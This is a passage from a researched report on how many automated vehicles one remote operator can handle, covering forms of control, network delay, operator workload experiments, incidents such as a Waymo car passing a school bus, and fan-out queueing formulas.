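Switching creates a further problem when operators are supposed to keep watching all their vehicles. Colley and colleagues discuss a question that Hashimoto and colleagues raised about automated carts in Japan: if one person is responsible for N carts and has to take over one, how many additional operators do the others need? Hashimoto and colleagues put the upper limit at N−1, or one person for each remaining cart. They also asked how hard it would be for one operator to understand what is happening with several vehicles in an emergency.

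A reserve of N−1 people would cancel the saving from sharing an operator, and it would be necessary only if every remaining vehicle needed someone's full attention. If the vehicles only need watching, colleagues can share them. Suppose five operators each watch five vehicles. When one operator becomes busy with a single vehicle, the other four can each take one more and watch six, which is within the range where Coventry's participants did best. If a second operator becomes busy, the remaining three must watch 23 vehicles, seven or eight each. With a third busy, the last two would have 11 each, more than anyone watched at Coventry.

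So this team could cope with one difficult vehicle without any reserve, and perhaps briefly with two. However, the calculation assumes that colleagues can take on unfamiliar vehicles immediately. They would first have to learn where each one was and what it was doing, just when the team was busiest.

The operator can instead let the other vehicles stop or carry on unwatched. Stopping is easiest where the vehicles are slow and have a route largely to themselves, as in the Japanese town of Eiheiji. At an early stage there, one remote driver operated two vehicles, according to SIP-adus, a Japanese government research programme on automated driving. Kato (2021) later reported plans for one operator to monitor and control three or more. The carts followed a guide wire and carried 1,654 passengers in 100 days, or about 17 a day.

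Those conditions make sharing an operator easier. A guide wire removes most questions about where a cart should go, and a stopped cart on a quiet path inconveniences few people. Kato's figure is also a goal, not a measured limit, so it can't be applied to robotaxis in a city.

### Extra screens and messages

More information could help an operator understand a scene, but only if it is relevant to the decision. In another experiment in her thesis, Mutzenich found that people who saw a rear-view picture alongside a forward-facing video answered questions testing their situation awareness less accurately than people who saw only the forward view. Adding sound made no difference.

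The result shows that an irrelevant picture can distract people, but it isn't a good reason to remove rear cameras, which an operator would need when reversing a car. None of the questions concerned anything behind the car, and the extra picture covered part of the forward view.

Additional information can also be worth the time it takes. In the left-turn experiment, Schrank and colleagues sometimes drew boxes around relevant road users. In fog, the boxes reduced collisions from 0.41 to 0.11 per turn. Across all conditions, however, people took 28 seconds to decide with the boxes and 23 without them, including time spent waiting for a gap. A manager who measured only requests handled per hour might wrongly conclude that the boxes made operators worse.

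Messages about other vehicles are harder to justify while an operator is busy. Linkov and Vanžura cite research in which the sound of an arriving text message reduced ordinary drivers' situation awareness for 10 to 30 seconds. If remote operators react similarly, an alert about a second car could disrupt much of a short request, even if the operator doesn't open it. A control centre could reduce this disruption by sending new requests to free operators and interrupting busy ones only for urgent requests.

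### Fatigue over a shift

Like Coventry's trials, these experiments were much shorter than a working day. Mutzenich's headset study lasted 30 to 45 minutes, and the DLR workplace experiment lasted about two and a half hours, including training and questionnaires.

The *NAVI Research Poster* (2025), from a robotaxi project at Iowa State University, distinguishes passive fatigue, which comes from long periods with too little to do, from active fatigue, which comes from sustained effort. A remote operator could experience both in one shift if a rush of requests followed a quiet morning. Linkov and Vanžura report that fatigue reduces situation awareness, but the evidence comes from research on ordinary driving.

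The Iowa State researchers argue that queues and people have each been studied well, but that the effect of queues on people has not. Their pilot had only two participants, far too few to set the length of a shift. Both reported that they improved a lot with practice, which suggests that future experiments need a training period so that learning doesn't hide fatigue.

They also compare ways of assigning requests. Sending each request to the operator who has been idle longest spreads the work evenly. Sending it to one who already knows the local road layout could shorten the first look, but it could also overload that operator when something goes wrong across a neighbourhood. Assigning requests by local knowledge also conflicts with the case for giving neighbouring vehicles to different operators.

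## How the form of control changes the load on hands and eyes

The time an operator must spend on one vehicle depends partly on the kind of instruction the vehicle needs. An operator steering a robotaxi around a parked van needs both hands and almost constant attention until the car is past it. An operator who only has to confirm that the van is parked may finish in seconds. The forms of control in between shift progressively more of the work from the operator to the vehicle's software.

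### Steering from a distance

A remote driver watches live video and controls the car with a steering wheel and pedals. Because the car only has to apply the driver's commands and stop safely if the connection fails, remote driving can work even when the car's software can't interpret the scene at all.

Delay is the main technical problem. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues, 2025) measured it with a real Kia Soul on a commercial 5G network in Luxembourg City. Video took 202 milliseconds on average to travel from the car's camera to the driver's screen, and sometimes more than 300. The round trip for a command and its acknowledgement took 47 milliseconds. The car's steering could lag behind the driver's wheel by up to 750 milliseconds.

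At 10 mph, a car travels about 0.9 metres before the video reaches the remote driver, and up to 3.4 metres before the steering matches the driver's command. At 30 mph, the distances are about 2.7 and 10 metres. Delay also makes steering harder to judge. A driver who turns the wheel and sees no response may turn it further, then have to correct when the car responds to both movements.

Testouri and colleagues considered their system safe below 20 km/h (about 12 mph). They inferred this limit from the delays and didn't test how often people crashed at different speeds. Their video measurements were accurate only to about 50 milliseconds. They think better streaming could shorten the delay.

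The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected figures from several companies on the one-way delay between vehicle and remote operator. Nuro reported 200 milliseconds, and May Mobility reported 100 to 140, with a worst case of 500. Motional reported 300 milliseconds from vehicle to operator but 80 in the other direction, presumably because video takes longer to process and send than an instruction. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies whose operators take direct control, gave no figure.

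The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. Delay matters less for assistance because the vehicle steers itself and checks its surroundings before it moves. Waymo's median delays of 150 to 250 milliseconds would hamper someone steering at 30 mph, but they add little to the time a stopped car waits for an answer about traffic cones.

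### Why a remote driver can handle only one car

An operator can handle only one vehicle while driving remotely. The car needs continuous input, and the driver has to keep anticipating events because the video arrives late. Mutzenich's participants needed 5.8 seconds to understand a scene. If a remote driver looked at another vehicle for that long, their own car would travel 26 metres unwatched at 10 mph. The driver could stop first, but the car might then block the road, and the driver would need to check the traffic again before moving off.

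According to the experts in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, after passing the obstacle the remote driver still has to bring the car to a safe state, ask it to resume driving itself and, as with assistance, watch it before disconnecting.

Tesla relies on its 10 mph limit to reduce the risk. In its letter to the senator, which Futurism quotes, Tesla says that direct control lets it promptly move a car from "a compromising position".

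Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes that happened while Tesla's remote operators were driving, based on the company's reports to the US road safety regulator. In July 2025, an operator drove a car up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. In May 2026, an operator trying to get a car out of a dead-end street in Houston hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that a safety monitor was behind the wheel in the first two cases.

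Electrek points out that Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators intervene, so nobody can calculate a crash rate. Three crashes would be a good record over 10,000 rescues but a terrible one over 30. The low speed presumably limited the damage, but the Houston operator still didn't see the stump.

Software can prevent some of these mistakes. Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, describe "shared control", in which the operator steers but the car overrides commands that would cause a collision. This makes remote driving safer, but the operator still has to keep watching. It can also fail when a car has stopped for an object that isn't there, because the software may keep overriding the operator's commands to drive on.

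### Drawing a path or placing waypoints

An operator can instead draw a line for the car to follow. The car keeps itself on the line, so a network delay no longer disturbs the steering. But the operator has to plan the whole route and can't easily change it once the car is moving. Brecht and colleagues call this "trajectory guidance" and still classify it as remote driving. In their version, the car has no collision avoidance, so the operator has to keep watching it.

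With waypoints, the operator clicks a few points on the road and the car plans how to drive between them. The car must be able to check the points against its sensor data and find a safe path, which makes a careless click less dangerous. If the control centre trusts the car to drive unwatched, the operator could look away until it reaches the last point. But the car often has to stop and wait for more points, which makes the journey jerky.

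Guiding a car by clicking can be slow. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, 36 people guided a car about 50 metres along an American residential street by clicking on a series of photographs. They took an average of 77 seconds on the first attempt and 65 on the second, while a pedestrian could walk that distance in less than 40. These participants were learning an unfamiliar display, so trained operators would probably be faster, but they would also have to wait for a real car to move.

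The second attempt used a display that showed less information while the car was driving itself. Participants were significantly faster with it and rated it easier to use. However, everyone used the two displays in the same order on the same street, so practice could explain the improvement. A third of participants noticed no difference between the displays.

The researchers had also asked nine experts, five for remote driving and four for assistance, to rate how much an operator needs each of 57 pieces of information, from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (necessary). Ratings averaged 0.22 points higher for driving. For the time when the operator is in charge, for example, the experts rated the car's hazard lights 2.0 for driving and 1.0 for assistance.

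Maps, routes and trip information scored higher for remote assistance than for remote driving. This makes sense because a remote driver must follow what the car is doing now, while an assistant mostly decides where it should go next. But the groups were very small, and the researchers suspect that their members came from different parts of the industry, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful.

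### Choosing a path or a command

The operator has less to do if the car proposes the paths. In what Brecht and colleagues call "collaborative planning", the car shows several ways round an obstacle and the operator picks one. The operator still has to understand the scene and compare the options, but one click can replace a series of waypoints. The car has to detect the obstacle, identify the free space and produce at least one usable path. If every path it offers past a lorry crosses wet concrete, the operator needs another form of control.

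A command is less specific. Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, designed a tablet interface with commands such as "Bypass from Left", "Reroute" and "Progress Slowly". The software infers why the car has stopped and suggests suitable commands, and a second tab lists all the others in case the suggestions are wrong. The operator looks at the scene, picks a command and answers any follow-up questions. The car then has to turn "Bypass from Left" into a path and drive it safely.

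Fourteen people tested a mock-up of 175 linked screens in online sessions of about 90 minutes. Twelve had extensive experience operating ground vehicles remotely, many of them in the army, and the other two had helped develop such systems. The participants dealt with a police roadblock, a junction with heavy traffic and a static obstacle.

All but one participant thought that guiding a car by commands was realistic and desirable. Participants gave the interface an overall usability score of 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), about the same as the average of 21 earlier studies of other systems. Information quality scored worse, at 3.5 against an average of 3.0. On scales from −2 to 2, participants rated the interface 0.9 for usefulness and 1.1 for satisfaction.

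Their criticisms are more informative than the scores. One estimated that commands would work in seven cases out of ten and that the rest would still need manual driving. Several couldn't tell whether "Progress Slowly" would move the car a fixed distance or keep it going. Four preferred a steering wheel for entering the busy junction. One of them objected that drawing a path means creating "something static in a dynamic world", and she wanted to be able to change the manoeuvre immediately if, say, a motorcycle appeared.

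This objection applies to any instruction that takes longer to give than the situation lasts. A fallen tree will still be there by the time the operator has chosen a command, but a gap in traffic may have closed. The mock-up was a poor test of this because its still images didn't let participants judge other vehicles' speeds. Tener and Lanir kept the steering wheel and pedals at their proposed workstation so that operators could switch to driving.

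### Confirming yes or no

A yes-or-no answer needs the least input. The car sends a question or a proposed action, and the operator confirms or rejects it. May Mobility, like Aurora, rules out remote driving. Its agents can only suggest driving choices or approve those the vehicle proposes, including ones outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour.

Brecht and colleagues describe a related form called "perception modification", in which the operator corrects the car's model of its surroundings. If the car has stopped because heavy rain looks like a solid object, the operator can mark that space as free, and the car then plans its own path.

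These forms require the most from the vehicle, which has to do all the driving and also identify what it doesn't know, because a correct answer to the wrong question won't help. They also leave much of the mental work to the operator. Pressing "yes" may take less than a second, but the operator still has to look at the scene first, which took Mutzenich's participants nearly six seconds. A simpler input can't reduce handling time much below that unless the operator answers without looking properly.

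### How experts compared six forms of control

Brecht and colleagues asked eight experts from research and industry to compare six forms of control. The experts watched videos of five simulated scenes in which an automated vehicle had got stuck, and rated each form on five measures. The table shows the resulting ranks, averaged over the scenes, where 1 is best.

| Form of control | Time to finish | Risk if the operator makes a mistake | Coping with network problems | Controllability | Mental demand |
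|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control (wheel and pedals) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Shared control (with collision avoidance) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Trajectory guidance (drawing a path) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Waypoint guidance | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Collaborative planning (choosing a path) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Perception modification | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The experts expected the simpler inputs to be quicker and less tiring, but to give the operator less control. Their preferences depended on the scene. Perception modification was their first or joint first choice for a false obstacle in bad weather and for two scenes with badly parked vehicles. It was their last choice for a left turn through oncoming traffic, and half of them said it couldn't solve that problem. Shared control was their first choice for the turn but their last for the false obstacle.

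Shared control also came first in a separate overall vote, even though the assistance methods did better on four of the five measures. The experts valued it because it would work in the widest range of situations. Brecht and colleagues therefore recommend that a control centre offer shared control, collaborative planning and perception modification.

These rankings are informed guesses by experts who saw only diagrams of the forms of control. Nobody timed an operator using any of them. Earlier studies had compared other forms only with direct control, but Colley and colleagues have since tested three forms of assistance with one to four requests at a time.

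### How much time a simpler input saves

The experts ranked perception modification and collaborative planning as the fastest partly because they assumed the operator could disconnect right after giving the instruction. Tener and Lanir assume the operator has to monitor the car until it has resolved the situation. They say it is therefore unclear whether, or by how much, commands save time compared with driving.

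A hypothetical example shows why this matters. Suppose an operator takes 60 seconds to draw a path and 10 seconds to consider the paths that the car proposes. If none of the proposals is any good, the operator still has to draw one. If *p* is the share of requests with at least one good proposal, the average time is:

10 + 60 × (1 − *p*) seconds

If the car's proposal is good in 90 percent of cases, a request takes 16 seconds on average, almost three-quarters less than without proposals. Proposals save time on average as long as more than one in six is good. But a request with a bad proposal takes 70 seconds, longer than if the car had proposed nothing, and any other vehicles that need the same operator have to wait.

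If the operator also has to watch the car for another 30 seconds while it drives round the obstacle, the average handling time rises to 46 seconds with proposals and 90 with drawing. Proposals still save 44 seconds per request, but that is now only about half of the handling time with drawing. As proposals improve, watching the car, which better controls won't shorten, will take up most of the remaining time.

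Tener and Lanir suggest that an operator could recover some of this time by helping a second vehicle while the first carries out its instruction. Whether that is acceptable depends on how reliably the first vehicle follows instructions unwatched, which a usability test of a mock-up can't measure.

### A wrong answer in Austin

A quick answer saves time only if it is right, and in the school bus case that the senator's office cited, it was wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires, and was the first vehicle to do so.

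The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the agent answered, and nobody crashed.

The NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause. The senator's office asked whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information, or whether the agent lacked a US driving licence. The licence explanation is less likely because the agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its overseas staff. The agent may have misread the video, or may have seen other cars passing and assumed the bus was about to leave.

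The car's ability to reject dangerous advice was of little use here, because it had asked about something it couldn't judge. Tener and Lanir propose that operators should be able to override a car's caution when the obstacle is "logical", such as a shadow or a solid line, but not when it is physical, such as a deep puddle. That rule would have allowed an override for the school bus, because the stop arms left the car room to drive past, even though they were there to protect children who might step into the road. A car that can't distinguish a shadow from a solid object also can't determine whether the rule permits an override.

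One incident can't show how often agents give wrong answers, and the companies don't publish error rates. But in this case a wrong "no" sent an empty car past children boarding a bus, whereas a wrong "yes" would only have kept it waiting a little longer. A control centre could require a second agent to agree before a car passes a school bus, which would add handling time to only a small number of requests.

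## What happens when one to four requests arrive together

Quick forms of control matter most when several vehicles need the same operator at once. Colley and colleagues tested this by giving people one to four simultaneous requests and three ways of answering them. Participants could help several vehicles in quick succession, but as the number of requests rose, vehicles waited longer and more requests went unresolved. Colley and colleagues write that participants were most satisfied with two requests, but in their own figures satisfaction was highest with one.

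### The road works experiment

Twenty-three people aged 18 to 28, none of whom had operated vehicles remotely before, guided simulated automated vehicles through road works on a three-lane motorway. Each person used a single 27-inch monitor, a mouse and a keyboard. The vehicles approached the road works at about 120 km/h. They needed help because the road works were too complex for them or lay outside the conditions in which they could legally drive themselves.

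Each participant completed 12 trials, one for every combination of control form and number of requests, and so handled 30 requests. All the requests in a trial arrived together, and the participant had 120 seconds to resolve them. The order of the trials varied between participants, so practice should not have favoured any one combination.

In some trials, participants drew a path by dragging the mouse. In others, they clicked waypoints or chose from up to three paths that the vehicle proposed. Colley and colleagues treat all three as remote assistance because the vehicle controlled its own speed and avoided collisions.

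Participants could guide only one vehicle at a time and had to drag the next one into the main window before giving it instructions. The experiment therefore tested how quickly people can work through several requests by switching between them, not whether they can guide two vehicles at once.

Each vehicle had to cover 600 metres and already had a path for the first 200. The participant extended that path one stretch at a time. A vehicle that reached the end of its path stopped and held up the traffic behind it. At 120 km/h, a vehicle covers 200 metres in six seconds, so even if the vehicles braked, a participant with four requests had little time before all four needed attention.

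### How quickly participants had to act

At the default zoom level, guiding one vehicle to the end took at least ten drawn paths, seven waypoints or three path choices. With one request, the 120-second limit allowed 12 seconds for each drawn path, 17 for each waypoint and 40 for each path choice. With four requests, it allowed 3, 4.3 and 10 seconds, respectively.

Those intervals also had to cover finding the right vehicle, dragging it into the main window and deciding where it should go. Three seconds is very short for that, since people in Mutzenich's thesis needed almost six seconds just to understand an unfamiliar scene on a monitor. Participants in the road works experiment saw much the same scene every time, though, and could zoom out to cover more road with each input. The intervals therefore show how demanding the three forms were relative to each other, not how often participants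 clicked.

The forms also differ in how long a vehicle can drive on one instruction. With the minimum number of instructions over the 400 metres without a path, each drawn path covers about 40 metres and each chosen path about 130. At 50 km/h, a vehicle in the road works would reach the end of a drawn path in about 3 seconds and a chosen one in almost 10. A participant might therefore have time to help one or two other vehicles after choosing a path, before the first one stopped, but would barely have time to open another request after drawing one.

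### What got worse with more requests

When more requests arrived together, participants missed more of them and vehicles waited longer. Both increases were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but Colley and colleagues show the averages only in charts. Waiting time varied most between participants when four requests arrived together. The researchers suggest that participants differed in ability or in how they organised the work, but they did not compare strategies.

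When two vehicles need an instruction at the same moment, one has to wait, even with a perfect operator. The time limit also stayed at 120 seconds, so each vehicle's share of the participant's time fell from 120 seconds with one request to 30 with four. A participant who missed one of four requests had still resolved three in two minutes, three times as many as was possible in a trial with one. That is good for a control centre's total output, but passengers in the vehicle whose request was missed would still be waiting for help.

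The table gives the other main results, averaged over the three forms of control. Lane deviation per vehicle is the summed deviation divided by the number of requests.

| Measure | One request | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task load score (20-point scale, lower is better) | 5.50 | 7.77 | 8.85 | 9.54 |
| Usability score (0 to 100, higher is better) | 73.1 | 67.4 | 66.8 | 67.5 |
| Lane deviation, summed over all vehicles | 168 | 355 | 566 | 686 |
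| Lane deviation, per vehicle | 168 | 178 | 189 | 171 |
| Lane deviation, weighted by progress | 100 | 117 | 134 | 125 |

More than half of the rise in task load came with the second request. Scores were significantly higher with two, three or four requests than with one, but the researchers report no significant differences among the three higher counts. Even with four requests, the average score was just below the middle of the scale.

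Usability fell by about six points at the second request and then stayed level. This drop is less certain because, although the number of requests had a significant effect overall, no two request counts differed significantly from each other.

The researchers judged the quality of the paths by lane deviation, the distance between a vehicle and the middle of the nearest lane. Deviation per vehicle barely changed as the number of vehicles rose from one to four. The summed deviation rose fourfold, but it adds up every vehicle's deviation ten times a second, so it grows with the number of vehicles even if each drives equally well.

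The version weighted by progress is fairer because it averages the deviation at each point along the route. It rose by 17 percent with two requests, 34 percent with three and 25 percent with four. Over 600 metres, these totals average roughly 17 to 22 centimetres from the middle of a lane. Participants therefore became a little less precise when they had to switch between vehicles, but the third and fourth requests made no clear further difference.

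Part of the decline from one request to two may come from having to deal with two road layouts. The road works were always on the left when there was one request, but when there were several, some vehicles faced a mirrored version with the road works on the right. The researchers added the mirrored version to stop participants from getting too used to one layout, and they believed it was equally difficult.

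### Where participants looked

With one request, participants looked only at the main window. With two or more, they spent slightly over 60 percent of their viewing time on the main window, about 30 percent on the second vehicle at the edge of the screen and a few percent on the list of requests. These shares barely changed as the number of requests rose from two to four, or between forms of control.

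Colley and colleagues suggest that task difficulty may not affect how people use the screens. A simpler explanation is that the layout could show only two vehicles in detail. The third and fourth vehicles appeared only in the list, where participants rarely looked.

This could also explain why people's ratings changed so little after the second request, since a vehicle that is out of sight adds to the total waiting time without taking up much of the operator's attention. If so, a control centre shouldn't rely on its operators to feel overloaded before too many vehicles are waiting.

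### How much the form of control mattered

The form of control affected the task load score almost as much as the number of requests did. The average score was 3.7 points lower when participants chose a path than when they drew one, and 4.0 points lower with one request than with four. The form of control affected usability far more than the number of requests did.

| Measure | Choosing a path | Waypoints | Drawing a path |
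|---|---|---|---|
| Task load score | 6.06 | 7.95 | 9.74 |
| Usability score | 82.5 | 65.2 | 58.5 |
| Lane deviation, weighted by progress | 96 | 132 | 130 |
| Participants' order of preference | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Vehicles waited least when participants chose paths and most when they drew them, whatever the number of requests, but the size of the gap changed with that number. When drawing, participants moved the mouse very long distances even with just two vehicles. With four, missed requests rose sharply compared with the other forms. Some participants complained that drawing was too imprecise and too slow.

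These results give little reason to use drawing on its own. A drawn path is a series of closely spaced waypoints, so drawing needs a vehicle at least as capable as waypoints do. Colley and colleagues recommend choosing among proposed paths by default and using waypoints when none of the proposals works.

The experiment probably made path choice look better than it would in practice, because the vehicle always had at least one suitable path to offer. The researchers also ask who would be responsible if a proposed path caused a crash. An operator who had to choose a path every ten seconds would have little time to check each proposal, so putting all the blame on the operator would seem unfair.

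A Swedish experiment also suggests that the type of work matters more than switching itself. In *Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles*, Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues (2023) had 15 employees of the truck maker Scania look after ten simulated trucks. One truck needed permission to cross a lane marking to get past a bathtub. Another needed someone at a separate workstation with a steering wheel to drive it through a puddle.

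The researchers expected switching between monitoring, assisting and driving to take effort or time, but participants found it natural and said their workload came from solving the problems. They also worried about how they would cope if several trucks had problems at once, which suggests that they hadn't faced this in the experiment. Each participant had only five events to deal with in about an hour and a half, a much slower pace than in the road works experiment.

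### Were people happiest with two requests?

Colley and colleagues write that satisfaction peaked at two requests, and use this to narrow their recommended range. They measured satisfaction with a questionnaire in which people rate a system between pairs of opposite words, such as "pleasant" and "unpleasant". The averages were −0.86 with one request, −0.47 with both two and three, and −0.50 with four.

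One request had the lowest satisfaction score, and two, three and four requests scored about the same. According to the paper's results section, lower scores are better, so one request was the most satisfying.

The scores for the forms of control support the reading that lower is better. Choosing a path scored −1.20, waypoints −0.52 and drawing −0.01. If higher were better, participants would have been most satisfied with drawing, which they ranked last, found the most demanding and rated the least usable. The same mistake appears in the abstract's claim that choosing a path led to "lower satisfaction". This contradicts the discussion, which reports that choosing a path received the best rating on every measure.

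There would be no peak at two requests even if higher scores were better, because the average for three requests is the same.

The mistake is easy to make because researchers usually score this questionnaire the other way round. In *Method-oriented systematic review on the simple scale for acceptance measurement*, Zoellick, Kuhlmey and colleagues (2021) examined 128 studies that used it. The original scale runs from −2 to +2, with positive numbers favourable. Seventeen studies used a different range, and another 18 didn't report theirs. Tener and Lanir used the usual scoring, so their satisfaction score of 1.1 is favourable. The −1.20 for choosing a path is also favourable.

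At least one text copy of the road works paper omits the minus sign from the score for two requests, giving 0.47 instead of −0.47. This makes the difference between one and two requests look much larger than it was. Colley and colleagues have published their anonymised data and analysis scripts, so other researchers can check the scoring.

Even when read correctly, the satisfaction scores are weak evidence for a limit. The difference between one request and two was barely significant (p = 0.048). The researchers don't report a significant difference between one and three, although the averages are just as far apart. Zoellick and colleagues also question whether the questionnaire measures satisfaction separately from usefulness, because only two of ten statistical analyses reproduced that division.

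Ratings of usefulness followed a similar pattern in the road works experiment. On a scale where lower is better, they averaged 0.76 with one request and between 0.88 and 0.94 with more. People's opinions of the system got somewhat worse when a second request was added and then levelled off, while missed requests and waiting time kept growing.

### Is three requests the limit?

Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three requests may be an appropriate range because results diverge noticeably above three, but the averages don't show a general shift at that point. Between three and four requests, task load rose less than at either earlier step, and lane deviation weighted by progress fell slightly. The clearest shift was in the number of missed requests when participants drew paths for four vehicles.

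The range therefore combines forms of control with different limits. Even three requests may be too many for drawing, because waiting time was already high with two. The number of requests made less difference for choosing a path, and four may be manageable where a short wait is harmless.

The researchers acknowledge that the limit depends on how long vehicles can wait, how many missed requests are acceptable and whether other operators can take them, none of which a usability questionnaire can determine.

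The researchers also didn't test more than four simultaneous requests. The software could present up to seven, but they stopped at four because pilot tests had shown that four was very demanding.

A study of simulated air taxis suggests that the levelling-off in ratings wouldn't last. In *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, NASA, 2025), 12 licensed pilots handled radio calls for either four or twelve aircraft. With twelve, they rated their workload far higher, close to the top of the scale, even though the average call was slightly shorter (13.6 seconds, compared with 14.6 with four). Mistakes such as using the wrong call sign were common with both four and twelve aircraft.

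These pilots had to make several routine calls for every flight. Saephan and Sadler cite a NASA working group's view that workload depends more on how many exceptions need human help than on the number of aircraft. In the road works experiment, every vehicle needed help, so four of them could easily be more work than forty robotaxis when few of those need help.

Operators did best on almost every measure when they handled one request at a time, which is another reason for a control centre to send new requests to free operators. If everyone is busy, the experiment suggests that an operator can work through two or three similar requests when the vehicles propose good paths, but it gives much less support for routinely assigning three.

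### Which vehicle to help first

When several requests are open, the operator has to decide which one to handle next. One participant in the road works experiment wanted the main window to switch automatically to the most urgent vehicle after a short warning. Several of the people supervising Scania's simulated trucks wanted the system to rank alarms so they would know when to drop one task for another, and some had missed alarms altogether.

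Andersson and colleagues argue that such a ranking must consider the surroundings as well as the vehicle. A truck with a minor fault at a depot entrance may hold up more vehicles than one with a serious fault in a parking bay.

*FleetAgent* (2026) describes software designed to identify which vehicles in a fleet are likely to need an operator. It works from compact data messages and explains the situation to the operator. This could help the operator find the right vehicle and initially assess the scene faster, but the operator would still have to resolve each request.

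An operator could reduce waiting by helping vehicles in a better order, even without working faster. Suppose one vehicle has stopped and another still has 150 metres of path left. Helping the stopped vehicle first gets it moving, and the other may not have to stop. The reverse order would only keep the stopped vehicle waiting longer.

If the window switched automatically while the operator was drawing a path, the instruction could go to the wrong vehicle. It would be safer for the system to suggest the next vehicle and let the operator decide when to switch.

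### How the experiment differed from real work

The experiment left out several things that would slow a real operator down, including network delay, passengers to talk to and other screens to check. The road was also nearly straight. Participants guided vehicles for at most 24 minutes in total, over twelve trials of up to two minutes each, so the results apply to people who were still fresh.

The participants were also young, interested in automated vehicles, and played video games for an average of about 13 hours a week. Colley and colleagues regard their results as a best-case baseline. But in some ways the test was harder than real work, because the participants were novices who had to keep switching between three forms of control, whereas professionals would have weeks of practice with one system. Trained operators might therefore do better than these participants did, at least early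 in a shift.

Participants had practised with two requests at a time, which may have made two feel more familiar than three or four. They also completed only one trial of each combination, so one slip, such as losing track of a vehicle, could strongly affect a person's result for that combination.

The road works experiment was also harsh because every request arrived at the same instant. In the monitoring experiment by Bogg and Birrell, each vehicle had a problem about once every ten minutes. At that rate, four vehicles would produce a problem every two and a half minutes on average, which is longer than a trial in the road works experiment. The road works results are therefore more relevant to a sudden surge of requests than to normal operation.

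In one important way, though, even a surge would usually be harder than the experiment. Participants always knew why the vehicles had stopped and only had to learn one stretch of road works and its mirror image. A real operator might face a flooded street, a police officer directing traffic, a badly parked lorry and a school bus at once. Just understanding four unfamiliar scenes, at nearly six seconds each, would take about 23 of the 120 seconds.

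## How request rate, handling time and waiting set the number

When requests arrive at different times, as they usually do, the number of vehicles an operator can serve depends on how often each vehicle requests help, how long each request takes to handle and how long a vehicle can wait. Researchers use two formulas to combine these factors, one from robotics for a single operator and one from telephone engineering for a team.

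### One operator working alone

Robotics researchers use "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can keep working acceptably. Suppose a robotaxi drives for an hour on its own and then needs one minute of help. In each cycle of 61 minutes, it takes up one minute of the operator's time and leaves 60 for other vehicles, so the operator can serve 61 vehicles in turn. In general:

fan-out = (unattended running time ÷ handling time) + 1

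The 1 is the vehicle the operator is helping while the others run. If vehicles ran for only 20 minutes before needing two minutes of help, fan-out would be 11.

This is a maximum, because an operator can reach it only if each vehicle asks for help just as the operator finishes with the previous one. If the 61 robotaxis get stuck at random times instead, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of nearly six minutes, with about six of them stopped at any moment.

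Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the formula. A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. They add both delays to the handling time:

fan-out = unattended running time ÷ (handling time + waiting time) + 1

In the robotaxi example, an average wait of one minute cuts fan-out from 61 vehicles to 31. Cummings and Mitchell couldn't separate the time an operator needs to understand a problem from the rest of the handling time, because mouse clicks show when someone opens a problem but not when they understand it.

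In a test of the idea, 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on bombing missions. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. Three people used each of four versions of the display. The simplest was a table of text, and the most automated version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

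On average, handling took 82 seconds, waiting in the queue took 35, and delays because the operator hadn't noticed a problem lasted 264. In the busier sessions, adding the waits to the formula reduced predicted capacity by 36 percent with the most automated display, the smallest reduction, and by up to 67 percent with the others.

These drops are consistent with the formula, which implies that the percentage drop cannot exceed waiting time's share of waiting and handling time combined. For a drop of 67 percent, vehicles must wait at least twice as long as the operator spends helping them. On average, they waited 299 seconds for 82 seconds of help, more than three times as long.

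But the drops are predictions, because everyone supervised four drones and the experiment didn't show how many a person could manage. Waiting also grows with the number of vehicles, so a calculation for eight can't simply reuse a wait measured with four.

One display highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them. People using it became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected drones that needed help, and long queues built up. A tool can therefore reduce capacity if it takes up the operator's attention, even if it saves time on each request.

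Robotaxis that detect their own problems and call for help should avoid most of the unnoticed delays, which were the largest part of the waiting in this experiment.

Perkins (2025) argues in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* that older fan-out formulas are too optimistic because unattended running time combines how long a robot can work alone with how long a person chooses to leave it alone. An operator who checks every five minutes on a car that could run for an hour gains little from its ability to run longer. In three experiments, a model that separated the two times predicted fan-out significantly better than the older formulas did.

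### A team sharing a fleet

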